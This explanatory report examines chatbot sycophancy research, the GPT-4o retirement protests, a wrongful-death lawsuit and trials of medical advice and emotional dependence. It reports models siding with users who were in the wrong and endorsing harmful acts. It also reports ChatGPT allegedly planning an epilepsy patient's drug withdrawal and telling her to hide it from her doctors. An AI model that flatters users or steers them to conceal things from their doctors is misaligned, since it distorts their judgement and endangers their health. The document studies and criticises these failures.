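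Cheng and colleagues ran 11 models on three sets of text. One consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The team picked posts whose writers the forum's users had judged to be in the wrong, and the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes one case, in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had no bins.

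The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. On general advice questions, people endorsed what the writer had done or proposed in 39% of cases, and the models did so at a rate 48 percentage points higher.

*Science* reports that the models affirmed users "49% more often" than humans did. This figure appears to be the average of three percentage-point differences (51, 47 and 48). The proportional increase for the Reddit posts is undefined, because the human rate there was zero.

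For advice questions and harmful actions, the rates also leave out replies that took no clear side. With a typical model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements about harmful actions drew a reply that counted, so an endorsement rate of 47% means that the model endorsed the action in roughly one in ten of all the statements. In a 2025 preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues report that the findings hold under other definitions, including one that counts implicit approval.

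Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected to the human side of the comparison in a letter to *Science*, quoted in Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026). Meng argued that highly rated comments from strangers may not reflect how people talk face to face, and that humans flatter too. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single baseline is right, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen judges with no stake in the quarrel, and got similar results with paid online workers. They don't know whether the writers' own friends would have been as indulgent as the chatbots. If so, chatbots would be less unusual, but their flattery could still do harm.

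### What one flattering conversation does

Cheng and colleagues measured the effects in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, assigning each at random to a flattering or a disapproving reply. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot over eight rounds. The flattering chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

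Participants then rated on seven-point scales how far they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to mend things, for instance by apologising. The table shows how flattery changed these ratings compared with disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Conviction of being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, reply in a warm or a machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
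| Imagined quarrel, reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The live chat is the most realistic of the three and had the smallest effects, perhaps because people have firmer views about their own quarrels than about a stranger's. Its percentages imply that average conviction was about 4.2 after disapproval and 5.2 after flattery, while willingness to repair was about 4.9 after disapproval and 4.4 after flattery. On average, then, even the flattered participants were somewhat inclined to make up. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Writing an apology for an experiment is easier than sending one, but this result is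 more concrete than a rating.

Participants rated the quality of the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher than that of the disapproving ones. In the two experiments for which Cheng and colleagues give percentages, participants trusted the flattering model's competence 6 to 8% more and its integrity 6 to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. If their trust had been well calibrated, they would have trusted the flattering model less, at least in the imagined quarrels, where its reply contradicted the judgement of nearly everyone else.

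People trusted replies less when told that an AI had written them, but flattery swayed their judgement about as much. A neutral tone did not change this effect either. People who saw their adviser as more objective were more strongly affected, and many participants described the flattering chatbot as fair or honest.

Users may have missed the flattery partly because of its wording. According to Stanford (2026), the models rarely told users outright that they were right, and tended to use neutral, academic-sounding language. When someone asked about deceiving a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, a model replied that the actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's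 point of view, and they suggest that this might be why users became less willing to apologise.

### What a short experiment cannot show

Every participant got either flattery or disapproval, so the difference between the groups could come from flattery making people surer of themselves, criticism making them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because people often took neutral replies as approval. That was reasonable, but it means we don't know how the flattered group would compare with people who never asked a chatbot.

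It is also unclear who was right in the conflicts that participants discussed in the live chat. They chose conflicts that resembled the examples, but no crowd judged their particular cases. Some of them may have owed nobody an apology, in which case the chatbot that took their side gave the better advice. The result shows that a chatbot's agreement can change how people see their own quarrels, though in some cases it might make their view more accurate.

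The experiments measured intentions straight after one conversation, so they can't show whether anyone later refused to apologise or lost a friend, or how long the effect lasted. People who are flattered every day might become steadily more certain of themselves, or they might learn to discount the flattery.

The title's claim that flattery "promotes dependence" goes further than the measurements. Participants said they would be more likely to use the model again, but people can also want to reuse a service because it is good. Cheng and colleagues did not measure emotional dependence. They also chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid upsetting anyone, and recruited only English speakers in the United States, so the findings are weak evidence about people in a crisis or countries with different ideas of when to apologise.

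### Protests, a reprieve and retirement

By August 2025, many regular users had spent far more than eight rounds with GPT-4o. On 7 August, OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Wu recounts that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy at the launch. Protests began within hours, many of them on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

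*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from nine days that August. In about 27% of them, users expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and in 13% they said they relied on it for work or similar tasks, with some posts doing both. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had cried all morning. Others were angry mainly because nobody had asked them, and wrote about choice as a right that OpenAI had taken away.

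The distress fits part of the definition of emotional dependence, but the posts are weak evidence of how common it was. They came from only 381 accounts, and Lai warns that people write for an audience on social media and may exaggerate their grief. A post also can't show whether its author had withdrawn from other people. Users of the companion app Replika had reacted in much the same way when its makers removed romantic features. This case was unusual because the grief concerned a general-purpose assistant that the same company was still running with a different model.

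The users who protested in August had reasons besides flattery for wanting GPT-4o back. They praised its creativity and complained that GPT-5 was worse at their work. The version they were asking for may well have flattered them too, but OpenAI considered it more balanced than the April update, which it had withdrawn more than three months earlier.

In September 2025, after GPT-4o's reprieve, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could still switch to another model mid-conversation if the subject became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. People who wanted GPT-4o for comfort could lose it just when they wanted comfort. In November, an OpenAI employee who posts on X as roon called the model "insufficiently aligned" and said they hoped it would die soon.

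OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now had the features people missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That could still be several hundred thousand people. The restored model was only for paying customers, so the share among them must have been higher than the 0.1% of all users.

Business customers could keep GPT-4o in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could still use a version through the API, OpenAI's service for connecting other programs to its models. But Wu notes that the most recent fixed version there dated from November 2024, so users with the technical skill to switch to the API could not be sure of finding the same model.

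Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and sorted them using GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the retired model. People wanted to keep GPT-4o because of the value they had built up through long use, and they questioned whether its replacements were adequate and whether OpenAI had decided fairly. Because the hashtag selects people who opposed the retirement, the posts don't show how many users were indifferent or relieved. They still give OpenAI a reason to treat withdrawing a model as a possible source of harm, even if this one was worth withdrawing.

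### What later models changed

OpenAI says that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends, citing an October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report. OpenAI also reports that newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. OpenAI designed and scored these tests itself. It had also faced at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, which gave it a strong interest in showing improvement.

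Independent tests also found improvements. Researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, found the later GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. Digital Trends gives no figures for either study. A model that no longer confirms a user's delusions might still tell him he was right to shout at his wife, so these results don't show how much everyday flattery has declined.

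Repeating the Reddit test on each new model would give a better idea of whether chatbots still flatter. The Decoder lists both GPT-4o and GPT-5 among the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested, but it reports only averages. Users disagree about whether ChatGPT still flatters. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, and it agreed with part of that. When the journalist claimed the opposite in a fresh chat, it answered, "Broadly, yes." Chatbots give varying answers to the same question, so a single pair of replies proves very little, but making opposite claims in separate chats is a good design for a larger test because comparing the replies reveals any lean towards the user.

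### Whether the newer models lost empathy

Many protesters had called GPT-5 and its successors cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested that complaint on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten user messages each, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. Each model went through every conversation five times, which produced 2,100 replies in total. A language model scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities, taking the earlier messages into account.

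The average scores for empathy were 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, a difference small enough to be chance. But the score for recognising a crisis rose from 8.41 with GPT-4o to 9.20 with GPT-5-mini, while the score for safe advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis dropped to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never went below 7.8. GPT-5-mini gave less safe advice about panic attacks, scoring 7.64 to GPT-4o's 9.68.

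These results are better evidence about crises than about empathy. The empathy scores were all near the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference to appear. The instructions also told every model to be warm, which could have hidden the change that users complained about. GPT-5-mini is the smallest model of its generation, and most ChatGPT users had moved to GPT-5.2 by the time of the retirement. No human checked the scores, and the scoring tool belongs to a company that one author founded.

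Keeman and Keeman suggest that people remembered GPT-4o's best replies. Its empathy scores varied slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, so it may have produced more replies that felt unusually understanding, along with some poor ones that users forgot. But o4-mini's scores varied even more, and nobody campaigned to save it, which they attribute to few people using it for conversation. This is plausible, but they didn't ask any users what they remembered.

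They also didn't measure flattery. Their definition of empathy includes validating the user's feelings, so a reply that wrongly took the user's side could score well. A model could become more or less sycophantic without its empathy score changing.

OpenAI responded to the complaints by giving GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality and letting users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that this need not bring back the harm, since a warm tone did not change how flattery affected people's judgement. A chatbot could be kind to a man and still tell him that he owes his brother an apology. However, Meng warns in a letter that a chatbot may seem less empathetic if it agrees less, and users who miss GPT-4o might not accept a chatbot that is kind but agrees with them less.

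## A medication plan from ChatGPT, and experiments on medical advice

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, died in February 2026 after she stopped taking the medicine that controlled her epilepsy. Her parents, Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 27 October. They allege that ChatGPT planned the withdrawal and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. No court has ruled on their claims, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*.

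The public details come from the complaint by the parents' lawyers and from reporters at *The New York Times* who, according to IBTimes UK's *'Don't Tell Your Doctor'*, reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT. The messages are the better evidence of what the chatbot wrote, because lawyers choose the quotations that help their case.

### What Wan asked and what ChatGPT answered

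Wan began using ChatGPT in 2023 and averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Woman dies after ChatGPT allegedly advised her to reduce epilepsy medication*, which relays the *Times* report. That May, she asked whether she could take less of a new antidepressant than prescribed without telling her doctor, and the chatbot answered that she could.

In November Amazon told her it was eliminating her job. She needed a new one by mid-February to stay in the United States, and she feared that lamotrigine, her anti-seizure drug, was slowing her thinking and speech. In January 2026 she asked GPT-4o about lowering the dose. The model, already known for agreeing with its users, called the idea reasonable and "entirely achievable in your current circumstances". It then produced schedules for lowering the dose further. Within hours, it went from advising her to see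 a doctor to praising her for no longer "relying on a doctor's prescription".

Wan worried about the plan throughout, on at least 158 occasions by the *Times*'s count. ChatGPT only occasionally told her to talk to her doctors, according to Cox Media Group's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026). When she became confused while typing, ChatGPT described the confusion as a sign that her brain was taking back control from the drug. When she wrote that she felt a little scared, it answered, "You have absolutely no need to worry." Near the end she asked whether she should start taking the medicine again, and ChatGPT told her to stay off it.

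The parents allege in their complaint that the chatbot first recommended medical supervision and then devised a plan for stopping the drug altogether, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*. They allege that before a medical appointment in late January it told her, "Do not mention Lam reduction plan," and that it praised her for refusing a blood test, which could have revealed how little of the drug she was taking. On 9 February she reported a seizure and difficulty speaking, and according to the complaint the chatbot still encouraged her to continue.

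The medical examiner estimated that Wan died on 12 February and gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, a term used when someone with epilepsy dies and there is no other clear explanation. A test found very little lamotrigine in her blood. That fits with her having stopped the drug, but people who take their medicine can die this way too, and IBTimes UK notes that the findings do not establish that ChatGPT caused her death. No one can know what she would have done without ChatGPT. She had strong reasons for wanting to stop, but she also kept asking for reassurance, which suggests that a firm answer might have changed her mind.

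Her neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, told the *Times* that he would not have considered reducing the drug for a patient like her, and that telling her to stop a medicine that was clearly working would have been malpractice. If the quoted messages are representative, the advice was bad by ordinary medical standards, whoever is legally responsible for it.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. He also said Wan had used an older model that is no longer available, and that newer ones are better at recognising when someone may need urgent attention. But OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT only on the day after her estimated death, so the model was still available the whole time she was following its plan.

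### The argument about OpenAI's own rules

The parents accuse OpenAI of negligence, defective product design and practising medicine without a licence. They also argue that OpenAI's Model Spec should have limited medication advice as strictly as it limits reproducing copyrighted text. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, users cannot override the Model Spec's copyright rule, but its guidance against regulated medical advice has lower authority.

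Under a complete ban, someone who realises at midnight that she has missed a tablet could no longer ask a chatbot what to do. A narrower rule, against planning withdrawal from a prescribed drug without the prescriber, would have covered what the parents describe. But a rule only helps if the model follows it, and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's guidelines already told models to give medical information without definitive advice and to refer people to licensed professionals, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Directional AI Advice*.

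Another plaintiff, who nearly died of a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), alleges that ChatGPT first told him to see a physician but left that advice out of later conversations, according to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*. He alleges that it also played down his symptoms and encouraged him to ignore the friends and relatives who urged him to seek care.

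Other users credit the chatbot with saving their lives. Bethany Crystal, who runs a consulting business, woke from a nap with red spots on her legs and described them to ChatGPT. By her account, reported by Michigan Public (2026), it told her she needed immediate evaluation for a possible bleeding risk. Doctors eventually diagnosed an autoimmune disorder that can cause dangerous bleeding. Both kinds of story are weak evidence about the millions of ordinary conversations, because people sue over disasters and make videos about rescues.

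### The Oxford experiment

In a 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, which *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites, 32% of American adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

Bean, Payne and colleagues, a team led from the University of Oxford, tested whether chatbots improve that decision. They published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a student develops a very severe headache at the cinema. For each scenario, they agreed on the best of five options, which ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

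The team then recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and randomly assigned each to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

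When the researchers gave the models the whole scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that somewhat under half of the control group named one. The two did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action. Across all groups, 43% of these choices were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

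The second result matters more for a patient's safety, because someone who wrongly thinks she has a migraine but goes to hospital anyway will probably get the right treatment. The chatbots did no detectable harm on that measure, but they didn't help either.

### Where the information was lost

The table shows how often a relevant condition survived each stage between the doctors' scenario and the participant's answer.

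| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions it while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant includes it in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first loss happened largely because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. A doctor would routinely have asked, since patients often don't know which details matter. A man who reports a headache may not think to add that his neck is stiff. Some participants also asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which steered the model towards a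 single explanation.

The models made mistakes of their own. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a chatbot gave part of an American phone number and Australia's emergency number.

The second loss, which was at least as large, came from participants leaving a relevant condition out of their answers about half the time even after a model had mentioned it. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random would have scored about 34%, so the participants' judgement improved the list only slightly. One participant explained the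 choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

*CARE-Bench*, which tests how chatbots advise patients on the urgency of their symptoms, describes a related problem. A chatbot can answer a vague question with a mix of self-care tips, emergency warnings and requests for more information. Each part may be medically sound, but a worried person still has to work out which applies to her. The chatbot might be more useful if it asked a short question about the one symptom that would change its advice.

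Standard tests would not have predicted these failures. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and compared each model's score with the results of the people who used it. In several cases the model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. The team also replaced the participants with a second language model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, naming relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, and their scores for each scenario were unrelated to the human scores. At least in medicine, this is a serious problem for developers who want to test long conversations without recruiting people.

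The experiment has limits too. The participants were healthy people paid £2.25, and nobody was frightened or in pain. A real patient might describe her symptoms more carefully, or panic and leave out more. The scenarios also covered fairly common conditions, and search engines probably work best for those.

The conversations took place between August and October 2024, so the models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether real users would benefit. A better model could ask better questions, but it might do less to reduce the second loss, which depends on what people take from a reply.

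Unlike the Oxford participants, who often failed to use good advice, Wan told the chatbot a great deal over thousands of messages and followed much of what it told her. Her parents say that she relied on bad advice.

### Studies that found a benefit

Letting the chatbot lead the conversation can reduce the first loss. In *SymptomAI* (2026), Breda, Yousif and colleagues at Google randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a symptom checker built on the company's Gemini models. The users described their own symptoms. In one version, the user led the conversation, as people normally do with a chatbot. In the other four, the system kept asking questions before it gave a final list of possible diagnoses.

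The versions that asked questions were about 28% more accurate on average. In roughly three-quarters of cases, their top five suggestions included the diagnosis that the participant later reported getting from a doctor. It made no significant difference whether the system followed a standard list of doctors' questions or chose its own. On 517 conversations that clinicians assessed, the system's lists of diagnoses were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same transcripts.

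That comparison favoured the system, because the doctors could not examine the patients or ask their own questions. Participants reported their own diagnoses, and some probably misremembered them. More importantly, Breda and colleagues scored the system's list, not what people did after reading it, and they had no group without AI. The study is therefore good evidence that a chatbot should ask more questions, but it can't show whether patients would make better decisions.

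Medical knowledge helps people decide what to tell a chatbot and judge what it suggests. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students, most of them several years into their training. Those who used a language model picked the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those who worked without one. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model got it right and none of the others did. A medical student can recognise a good suggestion among several, even if she could not have thought of it herself. *What's the Difference?* (2026) points out that members of the public have little independent basis for checking a chatbot's recommendation.

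The best evidence on real care comes from a large public hospital in China, where Chen and colleagues randomly offered some patients a chatbot before their appointments. The trial covered more than 10,000 visits over a month. Only 17% of patients offered the chatbot used it, but the offer reduced the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%. It also raised the share of visits that included a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. If the offer affected only the patients who used the chatbot, it reduced their prescription rate by about 27 points and raised their testing rate by about 16.

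These changes matched the advice in the chat logs. The chatbot attached cautions to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers' fear of liability, because a company can get into trouble for recommending a drug but rarely for recommending a test. They did not vary the developers' rules, so their explanation is an interpretation.

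It is hard to tell whether the patients were better off. Doctors overprescribe antibiotics, so fewer prescriptions may well be an improvement, and patients offered the chatbot did not return to the hospital more often in the following two weeks. But some of the missing prescriptions may have been necessary and some of the extra tests useless. Patients offered the chatbot were also less satisfied with their visits and less inclined to follow their doctors' advice, though the doctors found them easier to talk to and clearer about their symptoms.

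### How to measure reliance

To find out whether people trust a system too much or too little, researchers need to look separately at its right answers and its wrong ones. Suppose a woman asks a health chatbot 100 questions, and it answers 80 correctly and 20 incorrectly. She has no answer key, and this is what she does:

| | Accepts | Rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 76 | 4 | 80 |
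| Wrong answers | 18 | 2 | 20 |

Underreliance is the share of right answers that she rejects (4 out of 80, or 5%). Overreliance is the share of wrong answers that she accepts (18 out of 20, or 90%).

Her overall acceptance rate of 94% may look sensible with a system that is usually right, but it hides how poorly she tells right answers from wrong ones. She accepts 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. A user who accepted everything would have 0% underreliance and 100% overreliance, and rejecting everything would reverse those figures. A user with well-calibrated trust would have low rates of both.

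Suppose the developer improves the chatbot so that it gets 90 answers right and 10 wrong. If the woman accepts nine of the 10 wrong answers, her overreliance is still 90%, because the figure measures the share of wrong answers she accepts. Greater accuracy makes wrong answers rarer, but it doesn't make the remaining ones look more suspicious.

Overreliance could even rise. After months of good answers she might stop checking, and the errors that remain after an improvement may be the hardest to spot. She still benefits, because she accepts nine wrong answers instead of 18. But if the better chatbot leads her to ask 300 questions instead of 100, it will give 30 wrong answers, and at the same rate she will accept 27 of them. She would then act on more bad advice than before, along with far more good advice.

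The two rates also don't reflect how serious each error is. A wrong answer about which plaster to buy counts as much as one about stopping an epilepsy drug. A study of medical advice should report dangerous errors separately.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found, in ordinary information search, that participants who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot's first answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Familiarity with chatbots also reduced accuracy when the answer was wrong, so experience alone did not make people better at spotting errors. A study that reported only average accuracy could have missed the effects of trust, because they partly cancel out.

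Participants in the Oxford study dropped about half of the relevant conditions that the models mentioned, so their underreliance was far above the woman's 5%. They also kept many irrelevant conditions. People can therefore rely too little and too much on the same chatbot, which suggests that reliance isn't simply a matter of how much faith they have in AI.

Some people reject correct advice because it doesn't look like care. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a small study in urban India, participants read transcripts of medical conversations. Several felt a consultation without a prescription had no value, and they often saw advice to rest as doing nothing. A chatbot could gain these people's trust by recommending tablets they don't need, but its advice would be worse.

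*Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published studies, found that people in experiments said they were less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. But this evidence came largely from people's stated intentions, which often differ from what they do.

### Warnings, stated doubt and prompts to check

Developers who want to reduce overreliance usually show a general warning that the chatbot makes mistakes, have the model express doubt about particular answers, or prompt users to check answers before acting on them. Each remedy has to get users to accept fewer wrong answers without making them reject too many right ones.

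A general warning may fail to do both. Suppose it makes the woman in the example 10 percentage points less likely to accept any answer. She now accepts 16 of the 20 wrong answers, so her overreliance falls from 90% to 80%. But she also accepts only 68 of the 80 right ones, so her underreliance rises from 5% to 15%. She rejects two more wrong answers and eight more right ones, which could still be a good trade if those two wrong answers might have killed her.

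Expressing doubt about particular answers can work better, provided that the model hedges more often when it is wrong. Suppose the chatbot hedges on 12 of its wrong answers and eight of its right ones, and the woman rejects every hedged answer and accepts the rest. Her overreliance falls to 40%, while her underreliance rises only to 10%. If the chatbot placed the same 20 hedges at random, she would on average reject 16 right answers and only four wrong ones.

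The medical trials described here don't settle how well these remedies work, because none of them compared the same advice with and without a warning. In the Chinese trial, which comes closest, the chatbot cautioned people about medicines in most of its replies about them, and those people later received fewer prescriptions, so the cautions probably had some influence. But Chen and colleagues randomised access to the whole chatbot, which also gave explanations and recommended tests. If cautions do work, they can also mislead. A warning about side effects that might protect a man about to take antibiotics for a cold could also frighten a woman off an epilepsy drug she needs.

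Researchers have tested these remedies in other settings, but they measured outcomes that are hard to compare. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists experiments on general warnings, cited sources, explanations and "cognitive forcing", which makes people think for themselves before they accept an answer, for example by asking for their own view first. One experiment measured whether people took diagnostic advice, another how often they disagreed with the AI and how accurate their decisions were, and a third what they believed and intended to share. If a warning makes people take less advice, they may have become better at spotting errors or merely more suspicious, and readers can tell which only if the trial reports both overreliance and underreliance.

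A chatbot also has to keep giving its warning as the conversation continues. In both lawsuits, the chatbot allegedly recommended seeing a doctor at first, but later did so only occasionally or not at all. A tester who read only the first reply would have found the right advice. Trials of warnings should therefore run for many exchanges and include users who push back, because someone who wants to stop her medicine may argue with the first refusal.

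How well a prompt to check a chatbot's advice works depends on where the user checks it. The control group in the Oxford experiment, who mostly used search engines and their own knowledge, named relevant conditions more often than the chatbot users did, so sending someone to an ordinary health website could be sensible. In the transcripts, some participants noticed a mistake and steered the conversation away from it. But asking the same chatbot again is a weak check, since whatever produced the first error may well produce it again. Wan raised her worries with ChatGPT at least 158 times. Her neurologist could have answered the question at once, but her parents allege that the chatbot was telling her to keep the plan from her doctors.

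## The OpenAI and MIT trial of emotional dependence

Someone can become emotionally dependent on a chatbot even if its advice is faultless, so tests of accuracy can't detect dependence. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two papers on emotional dependence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial with 981 people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) summarises the trial and adds an analysis of how people use ChatGPT in ordinary life. OpenAI employees co-wrote both papers, so the researchers had access to records that outsiders don't have.

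### How the trial worked

The team recruited 2,539 people online and gave each a new ChatGPT account to use for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. It randomly assigned each person one of three versions of ChatGPT and one of three kinds of conversation, making nine groups. The 981 people who finished, about 109 per group, each received $100.

One version of ChatGPT used only text. The other two spoke aloud, one in an engaging manner and the other in a more distant, professional manner. People with a voice version could still type, so the groups may have differed less than the team intended. Some participants got a personal prompt each day, such as one to reflect with ChatGPT's help on their most treasured memory. Others got daily practical prompts, on budgeting for example, and the rest could talk about anything.

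The team used four questionnaires, averaging each person's answers:

- Loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4.
- Socialising with family and friends, from 0 to 5.
- Emotional dependence on the chatbot, from 1 to 5, using questions that psychologists had developed for dependence on other people.
- Problematic use, from 1 to 5, meaning signs of compulsive or unhealthy use.

Participants answered the first two at the start and end of the month, but they didn't answer the questions on dependence and problematic use until a week in. If one version had made people dependent within days and the effect had then stayed level, their scores would have shown no change.

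### What random assignment showed

Because the groups were randomly assigned, a clear difference between them at the end would probably have come from the version of the chatbot or the kind of conversation. In their abstract, revised in October 2025, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of either.

In the first versions of the papers, from March 2025, the team adjusted for how long people had used ChatGPT and found that those with a voice version ended up less lonely and less dependent than those with text. This adjustment can undo the benefit of random assignment if the version affects how long people use it.

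Suppose 100 people get a text version of a chatbot and another 100 get a voice version. In each group, half the people are lonely and score 3 for loneliness, and the other half score 2. Only the lonely people in the text group talk for 20 minutes a day, but everyone in the voice group does because that version is more engaging. Neither version changes anyone's loneliness, so both groups average 2.5. But if we compare only people who talk for 20 minutes, the text users average 3 and the voice users 2.5, as if the voice version had relieved loneliness.

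The unadjusted comparison is safer, but it doesn't prove that the versions had the same effects. With about 327 people per version, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. Allowing for people's starting scores would make the trial somewhat more sensitive, but it could easily have missed a smaller effect.

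The trial also can't show whether using ChatGPT is better than not using it, because every group used it. On average, participants were less lonely and socialised less at the end of the month than at the beginning, but either change might have happened without ChatGPT. More than 60% of the people recruited did not complete the study, and those who did may have enjoyed talking to ChatGPT more than those who left.

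Participants used ChatGPT lightly, for five minutes a day. They exchanged a little over 300 messages each with it over the month, while Bowen Wan, the engineer who died after stopping her epilepsy medicine, averaged more than 1,500 a week.

### Why heavy users were worse off

Participants could use their accounts for longer, and a few used them far more than the rest. Fang and colleagues found that heavier users had worse outcomes whichever version they had. Phang and colleagues divided participants into ten groups by total usage time and found that those in the highest groups had become significantly more dependent and socialised significantly less.

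This is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. Heavy use may have reduced socialising, if evenings with ChatGPT replaced evenings with friends. Equally, people who were already socialising less may have used ChatGPT more. A man whose closest friend has just moved abroad has more evenings to fill, and he would report less socialising even if chatbots didn't exist. Both could be true of the same man if he starts talking to ChatGPT because he is lonely and then stops answering invitations. Something else, such as losing his job, could also give him more time to chat and less money for going out.

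The trial gives some evidence that loneliness came first, since people who were lonelier at the start showed more signs of emotion in their conversations. But the conversations could also have made people lonelier. Time spent and problematic use are also linked partly by definition, because a person who can't stop using something will tend to use it for longer.

A better test would be to recruit people who already use a chatbot for hours a day and limit a random half of them to 20 minutes. If the limited group began to see more of their friends, heavy use would be at least part of the reason they had been seeing less of them.

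### What ChatGPT's records add

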